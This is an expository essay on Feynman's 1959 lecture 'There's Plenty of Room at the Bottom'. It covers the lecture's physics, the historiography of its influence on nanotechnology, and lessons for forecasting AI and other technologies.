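# Feynman's "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" in arguments about AI capability and forecasting

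## What Feynman argued in 1959

The American physicist Richard Feynman gave the lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" on 29 December 1959 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), during the annual meeting of the American Physical Society. He argued that the known laws of physics allow people to store information, build computers and make machines near the atomic scale. Many people now treat the lecture as the origin of nanotechnology, though it gained that reputation only decades later.

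Some writers on artificial intelligence cite the lecture as an example of a technical vision that went far beyond what engineers delivered. For example, the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* compares the promises made by promoters of nanotechnology with those made by promoters of AI. Others use the lecture to support the claim that a superintelligence could engineer matter at the molecular scale, as in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

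A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every field, including science and engineering. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which also covers general wisdom and social skills. The definition doesn't include power over matter, so anyone who attributes that power to a superintelligence has to argue for it. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher bar, a system more capable than large organisations of humans. They still caution that such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could reshape matter at will with nanobots.

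Feynman's after-dinner talk puzzled some of the physicists in the room. One later told the science writer Ed Regis that they feared he meant "there are plenty of lousy jobs in physics", according to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010). Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* printed the transcript, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), two months after the talk. In it, Feynman described a field in which people had done little but could in principle do an enormous amount. He made claims about what physics permits, how someone might achieve it, and when, and these claims are not equally well supported. He separated the first from the other two himself, telling the audience before his main calculation that he would leave aside the question of how and discuss only "what is possible according to the laws of physics".

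### What physics permits

This is an in-principle argument, meaning an argument that known physical laws permit something, regardless of who builds it or how long that takes. Feynman's proposals needed no new laws. He contrasted them with anti-gravity, which would be possible only if the laws of physics turned out to be different from what physicists believe.

He began by asking why nobody could write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. A pinhead is a sixteenth of an inch across. Magnified 25,000 times, it would be a disc about 130 feet wide, which Feynman estimated has the same area as all the encyclopaedia's pages. (The estimate is sound if the volumes average 1,000 pages, since each page then gets about 80 square inches, or eight inches by ten.) The text therefore fits if the writing shrinks by a factor of 25,000. The smallest mark that must survive is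 a dot just visible to the eye, about 1/120 of an inch wide. After the reduction it is still 80 angstroms wide (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). In an ordinary metal that is 32 atoms across, so each dot covers about 1,000 atoms, which is plenty to form it.

Feynman then put the world's books at 24 million volumes, equivalent to a million encyclopaedias, which would fit on a million pinheads, or about three square yards of surface. People could carry everything in print as a pamphlet. Caltech's own library, then 120,000 volumes, would fit on one library card. This is also correct, since the same reduction brings those volumes down to about 15 square inches, the area of a three-by-five-inch card.

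All of this copies pages as pictures on a flat surface. The "plenty" in the title comes from two further steps: write in code, and use the inside of the material as well as its surface. Feynman allowed six or seven bits for each letter and arrived at about 10^15 bits for all the books. He represented each bit by a small cube of one metal or another, 5 atoms by 5 by 5, so that a few wandering atoms would not destroy it. That makes 125 atoms, which he rounded to 100:

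10^15 bits × 100 atoms per bit = 10^17 atoms

He said that 10^17 atoms would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch (0.127 millimetres) wide, about the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. His other figures roughly agree. If 32 atoms span 80 angstroms, neighbouring atoms sit 2.5 angstroms apart, so a cube of 10^17 atoms has about 464,000 atoms along each edge and is 0.116 millimetres wide. With the unrounded 125 atoms per bit, the edge is 500,000 atoms, or 0.125 millimetres. A bad guess about the number of books would have a limited effect on the width, because the edge grows only as the cube root of the number of bits. Ten times as much text would make the speck little more than twice as wide.

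Biology gave Feynman stronger evidence than his arithmetic did. He pointed out that DNA stores the information for building an organism in about 50 atoms per bit, half of what he had allowed in his own estimate. DNA is an existence proof, an example from nature showing that storage this dense is possible. It doesn't show that anyone could write 10^15 bits into a block of metal or read them back, because cells copy and read DNA with chemistry that has no counterpart in such a block.

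Feynman also argued more loosely from cells, which manufacture substances, move about and store information on a very small scale. He asked his audience to consider that people might make something equally small "which does what we want". Cells prove that tiny active machines can exist, but not that people can design them to order, and on that point Feynman claimed only to be inspired.

The best electron microscopes of the day could resolve about 10 angstroms, and Feynman wanted them to be a hundred times better. The electrons' wavelength, a twentieth of an angstrom, was short enough to allow this, but a theorem showed that lenses with steady, axially symmetric fields could not do much better than they already did. Feynman replied that every theorem has assumptions, and asked why the field had to be symmetrical. He was right that the theorem did not rule out other kinds of lenses, though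 he had no design to offer. He also did not explain how any microscope would see the bits buried in the middle of his speck.

Near the end of the talk, Feynman raised what he called the final question, whether people could arrange atoms one by one as they wished. He said that the principles of physics, as far as he could see, did not rule it out. He attached conditions that later quotations often drop. The arrangements had to be chemically stable, and he placed the achievement "in the great future". He added "I think" when he said that a physicist could in principle make any substance a chemist wrote down by putting the atoms where the chemist wanted them. He also expected that by the time his devices worked, chemists would have learned to synthesise "absolutely anything", so the physicist's method would be useless.

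### How it might be done

Feynman was much less sure about methods. To write on the pinhead, he suggested running the lenses of an electron microscope in reverse to focus a beam of ions to a tiny spot and deposit metal line by line, as a television tube draws its picture. He thought this might be slow, because ions crowded into a narrow beam repel one another. He also suggested a method using light and a photoelectric screen, but admitted that he did not know whether it would work. He was surest about how to read the pinhead, which required only techniques already in common use. An operator would press the raised metal letters into plastic, make a thin silica replica, shadow it with gold and look at it through an electron microscope.

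Feynman first proposed making small computers by evaporating metal and insulator in successive layers to build up a block of fine circuitry. Then, "just for amusement", he described a machine shop that makes smaller machine shops, the idea that later writers on molecular machines took up most eagerly.

Feynman used a car to estimate the size to aim for. If its parts have to be accurate to 4/10,000 of an inch, and that error shrinks to the width of 10 atoms, the whole car can shrink about 4,000 times, to roughly a millimetre across. The tools to make such parts would have to shrink by a similar factor.

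The starting point was the equipment that nuclear plants used for radioactive material, in which an operator moves a set of levers and mechanical "slave" hands copy the motion behind a shield. Feynman wanted electrically driven slave hands at a quarter of normal size. With them the operator makes a quarter-size lathe and other quarter-size tools, and uses those to make another set of hands a quarter as large again, one-sixteenth of the original. The operator then wires the new hands to the original levers and carries on. At each stage the operator makes ten sets for every one at the stage before, and all of them copy the same movements at once. Feynman described the first two reductions and left the rest to the audience. Six of them bring the tools to his target:

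| Reduction | Scale | Sets of tools | Material, as a share of one full-size set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 10 | 16% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 100 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1/256 | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 6 | 1/4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.0015% |

The total material shrinks at each step because the volume of each copy falls 64-fold while the number of copies rises only tenfold. This is why Feynman could say that materials cost nothing. He imagined a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale, which together would need less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. The figure is correct, since a billion divided by 4,000 cubed is 1.6 percent. But ten copies at each of six steps yield only a million lathes. A billion would take about 32 copies at each step, or three more tenfold rounds of copying at the final size.

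Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, read the scheme as a complete, remotely operated machine shop that repeatedly copies itself at quarter scale until it can handle matter at the nanoscale. Feynman's numbers go only as far as 1/4,000 scale, where a lathe one metre long becomes a quarter of a millimetre long, still big enough to see, and works to a tolerance of about ten atoms. Six further reductions would bring it to about 60 nanometres, or some 240 atoms long, which is too few atoms for a lathe in the ordinary sense. Feynman discussed placing single atoms as a separate topic, and he did not claim that the shrinking hands would lead to it.

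The difficulty Feynman took most seriously was accumulating imprecision. A pantograph, the jointed frame that copies a drawing at another size, can shrink a motion by much more than a factor of four in one step. But a chain of pantographs fails because each one adds the looseness of its own joints, and the last one shakes too much to be useful. The operator has to stop at every scale and make the tools more accurate before going on. Machinists already knew how to make a surface more accurate than the tools used to make it. Two plates rubbed together can end up with a matching hump and hollow, but three plates rubbed in every pairing can all fit one another only if all three are flat. Feynman relied on such techniques at each scale. He called his plan "a very long and very difficult program" and invited his listeners to find a better one.

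Other obstacles arise because some physical effects change with size. As parts shrink, weight matters less and the molecular attraction between surfaces (the van der Waals force) matters more, so a nut unscrewed from its bolt would stay stuck to it. Ordinary metals consist of grains, which cause problems when a part is hardly larger than a grain, so Feynman suggested plastics and glass. A large magnet contains millions of magnetic domains, regions whose atoms are all magnetized in the same direction, but a very small magnet has room for only one, so designers cannot simply scale a motor down. A tiny petrol engine would not run, because heat would escape before the fuel could explode.

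Feynman called electrical resistance a "serious" problem. A smaller circuit oscillates at a higher frequency, and high-frequency current keeps to a thin outer layer of the wire. The depth of that layer falls only with the square root of the circuit's scale. Shrinking a circuit a hundredfold therefore raises its resistance about tenfold, as long as the wire is thicker than the layer, while the other electrical quantities that govern its oscillation stay the same. He thought superconductors "or other tricks" might help. For most of these problems, he answered that engineers would have to redesign the device and that he saw no reason why they could not. That is a reasonable belief for a physicist, but a much weaker argument than his calculation about the speck of dust.

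The case for some of the proposed uses was weaker still. Feynman passed on a suggestion from his friend Albert Hibbs that a patient might swallow a mechanical surgeon, which would travel to the heart and cut out a faulty valve. He called it "a very wild idea". He said that small movable machines in general might or might not be useful but would surely be fun to make.

### When

The lecture contains few dates. Feynman said that people in the year 2000 would wonder why nobody had begun serious work in this direction until 1960. He came closest to a dated forecast when he half-jokingly imagined telling Caltech's librarian that her whole collection would fit on a card "ten years from now". He thought the ability to see and work at the level of atoms was a development that "cannot be avoided", but he didn't say when it would come.

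Feynman gave two reasons why so little had been done so far. In the part on storing information, he said that people had not got round to it. On moving single atoms, he said that "we are too big", which is harder to overcome than neglect. He did not estimate how long overcoming either would take.

To encourage work on miniaturization, Feynman proposed a contest in which high schools would send each other pins with ever smaller writing. He also announced two $1,000 prizes, which he would pay himself. One was for the first person to copy a page of a book at 1/25,000 of its linear size, so that an electron microscope could read it. The same reduction would fit the encyclopaedia on a pinhead. The other was for the first working electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch on a side, not counting the wires leading in. The motor had to rotate and be controllable from outside. Feynman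 still wanted to settle the wording of this second prize to avoid arguments about definitions.

The motor for one prize could be 0.4 millimetres wide, or about 1.6 million atoms, and the finest dots on the page for the other could be 32 atoms across, so neither required placing individual atoms. Feynman told the audience he did not expect the prizes to go unclaimed for very long.

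## How the lecture came to be called the origin of nanotechnology

In 1960, *Saturday Review* ran a synopsis of Feynman's talk, *Popular Science* printed a short version about making a car smaller than a dot, and *Life* mentioned it. Scientists then paid it little attention for twenty years, but later writers treated it as the starting point of nanotechnology. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences calls the talk a "clarion call" that shaped the next fifty years of nanoscience, and a review article, *Unveiling philosophy and social aspects of nanotechnology* (2022), still credits Feynman's vision with having "paved the way".

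Such statements mix a claim about priority, that Feynman described certain possibilities first, with a claim about influence, that what he said led to later work. *Apostolic Succession*, by the anthropologist Chris Toumey (2005), separates the two by comparing Feynman with Gregor Mendel, who published the principles of genetics decades before anyone built on them. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey 2008) explains that the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak said they had rediscovered those principles on their own. Mendel gets credit for publishing the principles first, but not for the botanists' results.

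Some of the ideas in Feynman's lecture had appeared earlier. In 1956 Arthur von Hippel, who headed a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed in *Science* that engineers build materials "from their atoms and molecules for the purpose at hand". Schulz (2013), in *Nanotechnology: a slightly different history*, judges von Hippel's specific ideas modest next to Feynman's, but the general aim was already in print. The shrinking mechanical hands had appeared in a 1942 Robert Heinlein story about an inventor who builds such devices, and Albert Hibbs told Feynman about the story shortly before the talk.

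### Toumey's search for influence

Toumey considered three developments crucial to nanotechnology and looked for Feynman's influence on each. In the early 1980s, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM invented the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which uses a sharp tip to image a surface atom by atom and can also move single atoms. In 1986, Binnig, Calvin Quate and Christoph Gerber introduced the atomic force microscope, which senses the forces between a tip and a surface. In 1990, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported using an STM to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM".

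He searched the Science Citation Index, a database of citations between articles, and found three citations of the lecture in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. It received fewer than ten citations in every year before 1992. By late 2004 it had been cited 336 times, with about three-quarters of those citations from 1995 onwards.

The early citations were mixed. In 1962 John Platt used the lecture to argue for better electron microscopes in biology. Marvin Freiser and Paul Marcus, writing about computers in 1969, dismissed the idea of storing information in single atoms as "completely vacuous". In 1970 a team published electron-microscope images of what they believed were single atoms. This was close to what Feynman had asked for, but they did not cite him.

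Toumey treats these counts as approximate. The index reproduces misspellings such as "Feymnan", its list of journals changes over time, and it lacks at least one important article that discusses the lecture. He may therefore have missed some citations, but probably not enough to show that a lecture with seven citations in twenty years had a large following. A bigger problem is that scientists don't cite everything that inspires them, so he also wrote to leading researchers and received eight replies.

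Four of these accounts came from people behind the three developments. Rohrer said that he and Binnig had not heard of the lecture until a couple of years after they first published on the STM, and perhaps not until after their Nobel Prize in 1986. Binnig had never read it. Quate wrote that the inventors only wanted a better way to examine tiny defects in oxides. These are memories from about twenty years later, but they are consistent with the American patents for both microscopes, which do not cite Feynman.

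Eigler, by contrast, had read the lecture as a graduate student, long before he moved any atoms, and he looked it up again within weeks of first moving them. He felt an "extraordinary affinity" with it but said that it had not influenced the technical aspects of his work. The lecture may still have helped to make moving atoms seem worth trying, and he might not be able to tell from memory whether it did.

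The other four, Chad Mirkin, James Tour, George Whitesides and Stan Williams, also said the lecture had not influenced their research. Tour had never read it. Whitesides thought that Feynman's enthusiasm had made small-scale science more respectable, especially among physicists, but that most people had entered the field for their own reasons and used Feynman afterwards to justify their interest.

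Gerber did not reply at the time, and Toumey could not locate Schweizer. The answers are good evidence about the two microscopes and the IBM letters, because they came from people who did that work. They are much weaker evidence about the thousands of other researchers in the field, because eight prominent scientists are not a representative sample.

### The revival

In November 1979 James Krumhansl and Yoh-Han Pao introduced a special issue of Physics Today by comparing twenty years of progress with what Feynman had described. Eric Drexler, then at MIT, learned of the lecture from this article, which is missing from the index. He had already begun developing his own ideas about molecular machines, and found the reference while preparing his first paper on them. Feynman's son Carl, a student at MIT, was "stunned" in 1980 to hear that anyone there knew of the talk. In 1981 Carl brought his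 father to a party at Drexler's apartment, where Feynman and Drexler discussed Drexler's paper.

Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981) mentions Feynman's talk in its first sentence. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) then introduced a wide audience to molecular nanotechnology, his proposal for molecular machines that build products with atomic precision. A later edition of the book reprints Feynman's lecture as a prelude to Drexler's chapters.

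Conrad Schneiker, an occasional graduate student at the University of Arizona, connected the lecture with the scanning tunneling microscope (STM). From 1985 he argued in unpublished papers that the microscope's tip could move atoms as Feynman had wanted, and he called the device a "Feynman Machine". Binnig and Rohrer used the phrase in their 1987 account of the microscope's invention, citing the lecture and an unpublished paper that Schneiker had co-written. Feynman seems to have learned about the STM from others, and Schneiker says he was the one who told Feynman what it could do.

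After Feynman died in 1988, *Science* printed an excerpt from the lecture in November 1991. The full text was reprinted twice in 1992, in the first issue of the *Journal of Microelectromechanical Systems* and in conference proceedings from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Those two reprints account for only 16 percent of the lecture's citations from 1993 to 2004, so easier access explains only part of the rise in citations. At a Senate hearing in June 1992, Al Gore said that even leading researchers had been surprised when they went back and read the speech.

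President Bill Clinton gave this origin story official backing in January 2000, when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, at Caltech. He quoted Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms "one by one, the way we want them", but left out Feynman's condition that the arrangements be chemically stable.

Toumey concludes that nanotechnology arose independently of the lecture and that interest in the lecture came afterwards. He speculates that a new science needed a founding story quickly, and that Feynman provided an early founding date and a famous name. In an editorial for the lecture's fiftieth anniversary, Nature Nanotechnology's editors (2009) accepted his citation count and said that, for the sake of variety, they discourage authors from mentioning the lecture at the start of articles.

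### Drexler's claim to Feynman's legacy

Drexler (2004) gives a different history in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*. He says the core of Feynman's vision was a general technology based on nanomachines that build things with atom-by-atom control. In his account, specialists in other fields then relabelled their work "nanotechnology" to share in the excitement, and the leaders of the new funding coalition narrowed the term to exclude the vision that had made it appealing. The lecture gives some support to his reading of Feynman, who spoke of wanting "a billion tiny factories" and of making substances atom by atom.

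The physicist Richard Jones replied in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, published on Soft Machines. He called the lecture an imaginative but "disparate set of ideas" with nothing in common except control on a small scale. Some of these ideas, such as very small writing in computing and precisely layered materials in lasers, had already transformed industry without molecular machines. Jones agreed that Feynman's ideas about tiny factories and the physical synthesis of chemicals had contributed to Drexler's vision. But he thought treating Drexler as Feynman's populariser underrated him, because Drexler's arguments relied heavily on biology, which Feynman had touched on only superficially.

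Drexler's 1981 paper supports Jones on this. Drexler attributes the plan of using machines to build smaller machines to Feynman, and says that makers of integrated circuits had followed the same basic approach of working from large to small. He argues that this approach probably cannot produce structures specified atom by atom, because it handles atoms in bulk. He proposes to start at the molecular scale instead, with the ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells according to genetic instructions. Engineers would design new proteins that assemble themselves into machines. Those machines would hold reacting molecules in position to build a second generation of machines from materials tougher than protein.

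The obvious objection to Drexler's plan in 1981 was that chemists could not predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler answered that engineers need to understand only enough proteins to build with. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each place, has about 10^1300 possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would still be 10^600 to use, so rarity alone would not rule the plan out. Nobody could find the good sequences by searching at random, so Drexler relied on design rules, such as where to place charged groups and chemical cross-links.

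Feynman's lecture contains none of this except the general appeal to cells. Drexler also combined the tiny factories with the placing of single atoms, which Feynman had discussed separately. In a 1983 talk that he described as "Plenty of Room" revisited, Feynman said he doubted that the shrinking hands from his original plan were "a sensible technique". Drexler can fairly claim to have developed some of Feynman's ideas, but he chose which of them to call central.

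The dispute was partly about research funding. Adam Keiper argued in The New Atlantis that members of Congress seemed to have Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in mind when they voted billions for research, but that none of the money had gone to it by the lecture's fiftieth anniversary. Jones rejected the claim that chemists and materials scientists had hijacked the programme. Keiper still disagreed with him about that, but accepted that emphasising Feynman can unfairly diminish Drexler's originality.

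### Evidence that the lecture did have influence

After Toumey's 2005 article appeared, some members of the Caltech community told him they disagreed. One said that the lecture's influence had spread through conversation, which a citation count does not measure. Toumey found this credible but almost impossible to verify. The explanation would apply best to Caltech, where many people knew Feynman. Joseph Polchinski, a student there from 1971 to 1975, recalls in *Memories of a Theoretical Physicist* (2017) a display of a miniature motor and a miniature page, both inspired by the lecture. Nobody won the prize for the page until 1985, so he may have merged memories from different times.

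The Caltech physicist Michael Roukes is a clear exception to Toumey's pattern. He wrote in *Plenty of Room Indeed*, a 2001 article in Scientific American, that the lecture had "profoundly inspired" his two decades of nanoscale research. He also complained that people seemed to take the talk as a licence for "laissez-faire in nanotechnology". Jonathan Post, a Caltech graduate, credited Feynman with leading him to a 1977 dissertation on "molecular cybernetics", which is evidence of Feynman's personal influence but only indirectly of the lecture's.

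Feynman's prizes provide the most direct evidence of the lecture's influence. Thomas Newman and Fabian Pease of Stanford produced the tiny page that won in 1985, then wrote to Feynman to claim the money. Williams made an exception for the challenge to build a tiny motor, but otherwise doubted that the lecture had led many people to do laboratory work.

Feynman could also have influenced scientists indirectly, through Drexler. The protein designer Carl Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's 1981 paper was "a key source" of his motivation. But Pabo took from it Drexler's own argument that people might design new proteins before they could predict how natural ones fold. William DeGrado, whom Drexler also named as someone who built on his ideas, had started designing proteins before he knew of the paper.

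The chemist Richard Smalley said that *Engines of Creation* led him to take an active interest in nanotechnology. Toumey wrote in a 2005 article that this interest eventually led to Smalley's Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. That cannot be right, because Smalley and his colleagues discovered them in 1985, a year before the book came out.

Toumey's conclusion therefore holds for the microscopes, but the lecture did have some influence. Anyone who cites it as a vision that others later carried out needs to show that the people who did the work were following it. That is easy to show for the prize-winning page, but the STM's inventors deny following it. The Kavli Foundation's *Feynman's Vision* makes the more modest claim that Feynman did not start the revolution but foretold it "in remarkably accurate detail". Even that claim depends on which details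 one picks, since he asked for better electron microscopes and did not foresee the STM.

The inventors worked independently of Feynman and had other aims, yet they found that they could move single atoms, which supports his claim that the laws of nature allowed it. But hardly anyone was trying to carry out his plan for most of the thirty years between the lecture and Eigler's xenon atoms, so that period does not measure how long the engineering took.

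## What the delay does and does not teach about forecasting

A dated record shows which of Feynman's claims came true, whatever caused the delays. Senturia (1994) was an early check of which ideas from Feynman's 1959 and 1983 talks had been achieved. The table gives the status of the 1959 lecture's main claims as of December 2026.

| Claim in the lecture | What happened | When | Years after the lecture |
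|---|---|---|---|
| Motor in a 1/64-inch cube | William McLellan built one | November 1960 | 1 |
| Caltech's library on one card in "ten years" | Missed | – | – |
| Book page at 1/25,000 scale | Thomas Newman wrote one | November 1985 | 26 |
| Single atoms put in place | Eigler and Schweizer spelled "IBM" | Published 1990 | 30 |
| Computer that recognises faces | Near-human accuracy | 2014 | 54 |
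| Text at about 100 atoms per bit | A Delft team used one atomic vacancy per bit | 2016 | 57 |
| General manufacture atom by atom | Not achieved | – | 67 so far |

McLellan, an engineer in Pasadena, built his motor during two and a half months of lunch hours, using a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick, according to Engineering and Science. The motor had 13 parts and met every condition Feynman had set. But because he needed only ordinary tools, it did little to advance small-scale manufacturing.

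Feynman's only dated forecast, a half-joking one about the library card, was wrong. Nobody wrote even one page at that scale until 1985. By his figures, the library's text takes about 5 trillion bits to encode. A two-terabyte memory card now holds more than three times that.

The 2016 result came closest to Feynman's speck of dust. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their colleagues used an STM to store an 8,128-bit passage from the lecture in the positions of missing chlorine atoms on a copper surface. They reached 502 terabits per square inch, a density at which Feynman's 10^15 bits would cover about two square inches. Each bit takes up 1.3 square nanometres, slightly less than one face of the cubes in Feynman's calculation, but the Delft memory has only one layer of bits instead of the speck's 100,000.

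### Computers that could "make judgments"

Feynman also forecast what smaller parts would do for computers. If the machines of 1959 had "millions of times as many elements", he said, they "could make judgments". They would work out the best way to do a calculation before starting it, and they would learn from experience to find better methods than the ones people had given them. His main example was recognising a face from any distance and in any light, which people do at once and no computer could then do. He reasoned from the brain, which has vastly more elements than those computers.

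A machine with that many parts of the kind available in 1959 would have been perhaps the size of the Pentagon. Feynman thought there might not be enough germanium in the world for its transistors, and that the machine would need the output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. It would also be slow, because no signal could cross it faster than light. The parts therefore had to shrink, and he saw nothing in physics to prevent it.

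His multiple was about right, though "millions" was never a sharp threshold. IBM's 7090, a large computer of 1959, had roughly 50,000 transistors. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion, about 4 million times as many. But in 2014, when the largest chips had only about 100,000 times as many transistors as the 7090, Facebook researchers described DeepFace, a program that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person almost as accurately as people can. At the other extreme, companies now train their biggest models on many thousands of chips at once, in the kind of large building that Feynman hoped miniaturization would make unnecessary.

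Feynman did not explain how all those elements would come to recognise anything. He mentioned experience in passing, but did not discuss learning algorithms or where the training data would come from. DeepFace learned from about four million labelled photographs. A B200 without a trained model can't tell a man from an apple. Anyone who had used his argument to predict when face recognition would arrive would have considered only the number of transistors, which was half of the problem.

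*Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) lists face recognition among the things engineers achieved "by other means" than nanotechnology. That is fair if nanotechnology means placing single atoms, but Feynman's first suggestion for making small computers was to deposit circuits in thin layers, and chipmakers do something similar.

### How close storage has come

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit Feynman with coming "within three orders of magnitude" of what engineers later achieved in storage, which would mean a factor of 1,000 or less. Their own numbers give a bigger gap. They put the storage element of a two-terabyte microSD card at 0.6 millimetres a side, against 0.125 for Feynman's speck, and note that it holds 1/57 as many bits. If both are cubes, the card's element has (0.6 / 0.125)^3, or about 110, times the volume:

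110 × 57 ≈ 6,300

That is nearly four orders of magnitude, and the true gap is probably wider. A microSD card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, and its memory chips, which are thin sheets several millimetres across, fill much of it. Counting the whole card gives a factor of about 5 million.

The delay does not count against Feynman's physics, because he gave no date for storing information in a speck. The gap between current storage and that speck shows how much room engineers still have to improve. Even if the gap were small, that would not make Feynman a good forecaster of the pace of progress.

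### Where the years went

A forecasting lag is the time between someone describing a possibility and someone achieving it. It can include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem, years of work with a suitable tool before the first demonstration, and more years before anyone puts the result to use. Feynman's examples differ greatly in how much of the lag falls in each period.

German researchers were using an electron beam for fine writing within months of the lecture, according to Engineering and Science's *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (1986). This was a crude version of the tool that Newman, then a graduate student, used for the miniature page in 1985. He already had the basic equipment and needed about a month of hard work to make the text legible. Feynman wrote to him that others had apparently made marks as small or smaller, but "no one tried to print an entire page". Newman's adviser,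 Fabian Pease, had first seen the lecture in 1966, but another student brought it to Newman's attention and suggested trying for the prize.

Neglect explains only part of the 26-year delay, though. Newman's computer-controlled beam drew the page as a grid of 512 by 512 dots. It came out of US Army-funded research on speeding up chip manufacture. A laboratory in 1960 could have written something very small, but probably not a whole page so easily.

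Moving atoms took longer because the tool did not exist yet. Binnig and Rohrer invented the STM in 1981, about 21 years after the talk, and Eigler and Schweizer published their arrangement of 35 xenon atoms about nine years after that. In the 36 years since, nobody has turned the technique into a manufacturing method. One reason, according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, is that arranging the atoms into letters took 22 hours at 4 degrees above absolute zero. That is 38 minutes per atom, and at that pace the 10^17 atoms in Feynman's speck would take about 7 trillion years. The Delft memory was a large advance on 35 atoms, but it came 26 years later and held about a kilobyte.

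Work on shrinking computers never paused. Companies had commercial reasons to make transistors smaller throughout, and revenue from each generation of chips paid for work on the next. Computing is the part of the lecture that most resembles AI today, and also the part where the delay was least due to people overlooking the idea.

### Possibility and timing

Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right about what is possible and desirable, but much worse at predicting when it will arrive. His examples come mostly from the MIT Media Lab of the 1980s and from technology companies. For example, a videophone was on display at the 1964 New York World's Fair, and people cited it for decades as something nobody wanted, until smartphones made video calls ordinary.

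Feynman's prizes fit this pattern well. As Pease noted in *Feynman's incentive prizes* (2011), Feynman expected both to be claimed quickly, but the page prize went unclaimed until 1985, nearly thirty times as long as the motor prize.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further, calling natural examples and rough physics calculations a "uniquely strong guide" to what engineers would achieve in the decades after the lecture. The record supports them on what was achievable, but not on when it would happen. Feynman's reasoning allowed for the motor, the page and atom-by-atom manufacture, but the motor took one year, the page took 26, and atom-by-atom manufacture has still not been achieved after 67.

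Early AI forecasts went wrong in the same way, though they named dates. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed them for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959, the year of Feynman's lecture, that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. That meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

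The lesson therefore applies to arguments about AI that rely only on what is possible. The brain's existence shows that matter can think, but not when anyone will build a machine that thinks better. The lesson applies less well to forecasts that extend measured trends in computing power or in what models can do. Feynman had no such trend to extend, because Gordon Moore first described the steady growth in the number of components on a chip six years after the lecture. A trend may not continue, but it gives a forecaster some evidence about timing, which the lecture lacked.

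A long delay in one technology also tells us little about another. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Twenty years later, Richard Jones found in *The slow road to digital matter*, on Soft Machines, that Kurzweil's kind of nanotechnology was "largely unrealised", while AI had undoubtedly made huge progress. Kurzweil used much the same method for both forecasts, yet his AI forecast may turn out to be close even though his nanotechnology forecast was badly wrong.

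### Which visions people remember

A more basic problem with learning anything from this single lecture is that it became famous only in the 1990s, as Eigler notes for the Kavli Foundation, when people had already moved atoms. If the STM had never worked, few writers would now be asking how Feynman foresaw this.

Other confident visions have been less successful. Reason's *Premature Prophets*, a review of W. Patrick McCray's book *The Visioneers*, describes plans for orbiting solar panels to power the Earth and for machines on the Moon that would throw raw material into space to build colonies. Supporters of these schemes could also appeal to known physics. A sample that includes Feynman but omits the space colonies will make in-principle arguments look like better predictors than they are. Admirers of Feynman's lecture introduce the same bias when they quote the speck of dust more often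 than the swallowable surgeon.

Selection can also distort in the other direction, since some of the favourite quotations of people who want to show that AI always disappoints are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it and that the article was full of errors. He also found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

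This problem applies fully to AI, because it comes from how people collect examples, and investment in the technology does not correct it. A fair test would start with a list of proposals that physicists and engineers considered possible in about 1960, chosen without regard to their outcomes, then count how many were achieved and record how long each took. Feynman's lecture would be one entry, or perhaps seven, because its claims fared so differently.

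### Benefits by another route

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* makes the fullest comparison between the nanotechnology and AI booms. When President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, he spoke of molecular computers the size of a teardrop with the power of the fastest supercomputers. A 2002 forecast put the market above $1 trillion by 2015. The public pictured tiny machines assembling things atom by atom. People instead got the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, nanocrystals that give television screens purer colours, and ever finer computer chips. The essay concludes that a popular picture of a technology can be "wrong in form and right in direction".

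Whether this is a success depends on what counts as nanotechnology. Scientific American's *A Big Bet on Nanotechnology Has Paid Off* credits the initiative with delivering more than it promised. Works in Progress excludes even the most advanced chips, because their makers still handle atoms in bulk. The chips are also weak evidence that the initiative succeeded, since the industry had been shrinking transistors for decades before 2000 and had every reason to continue.

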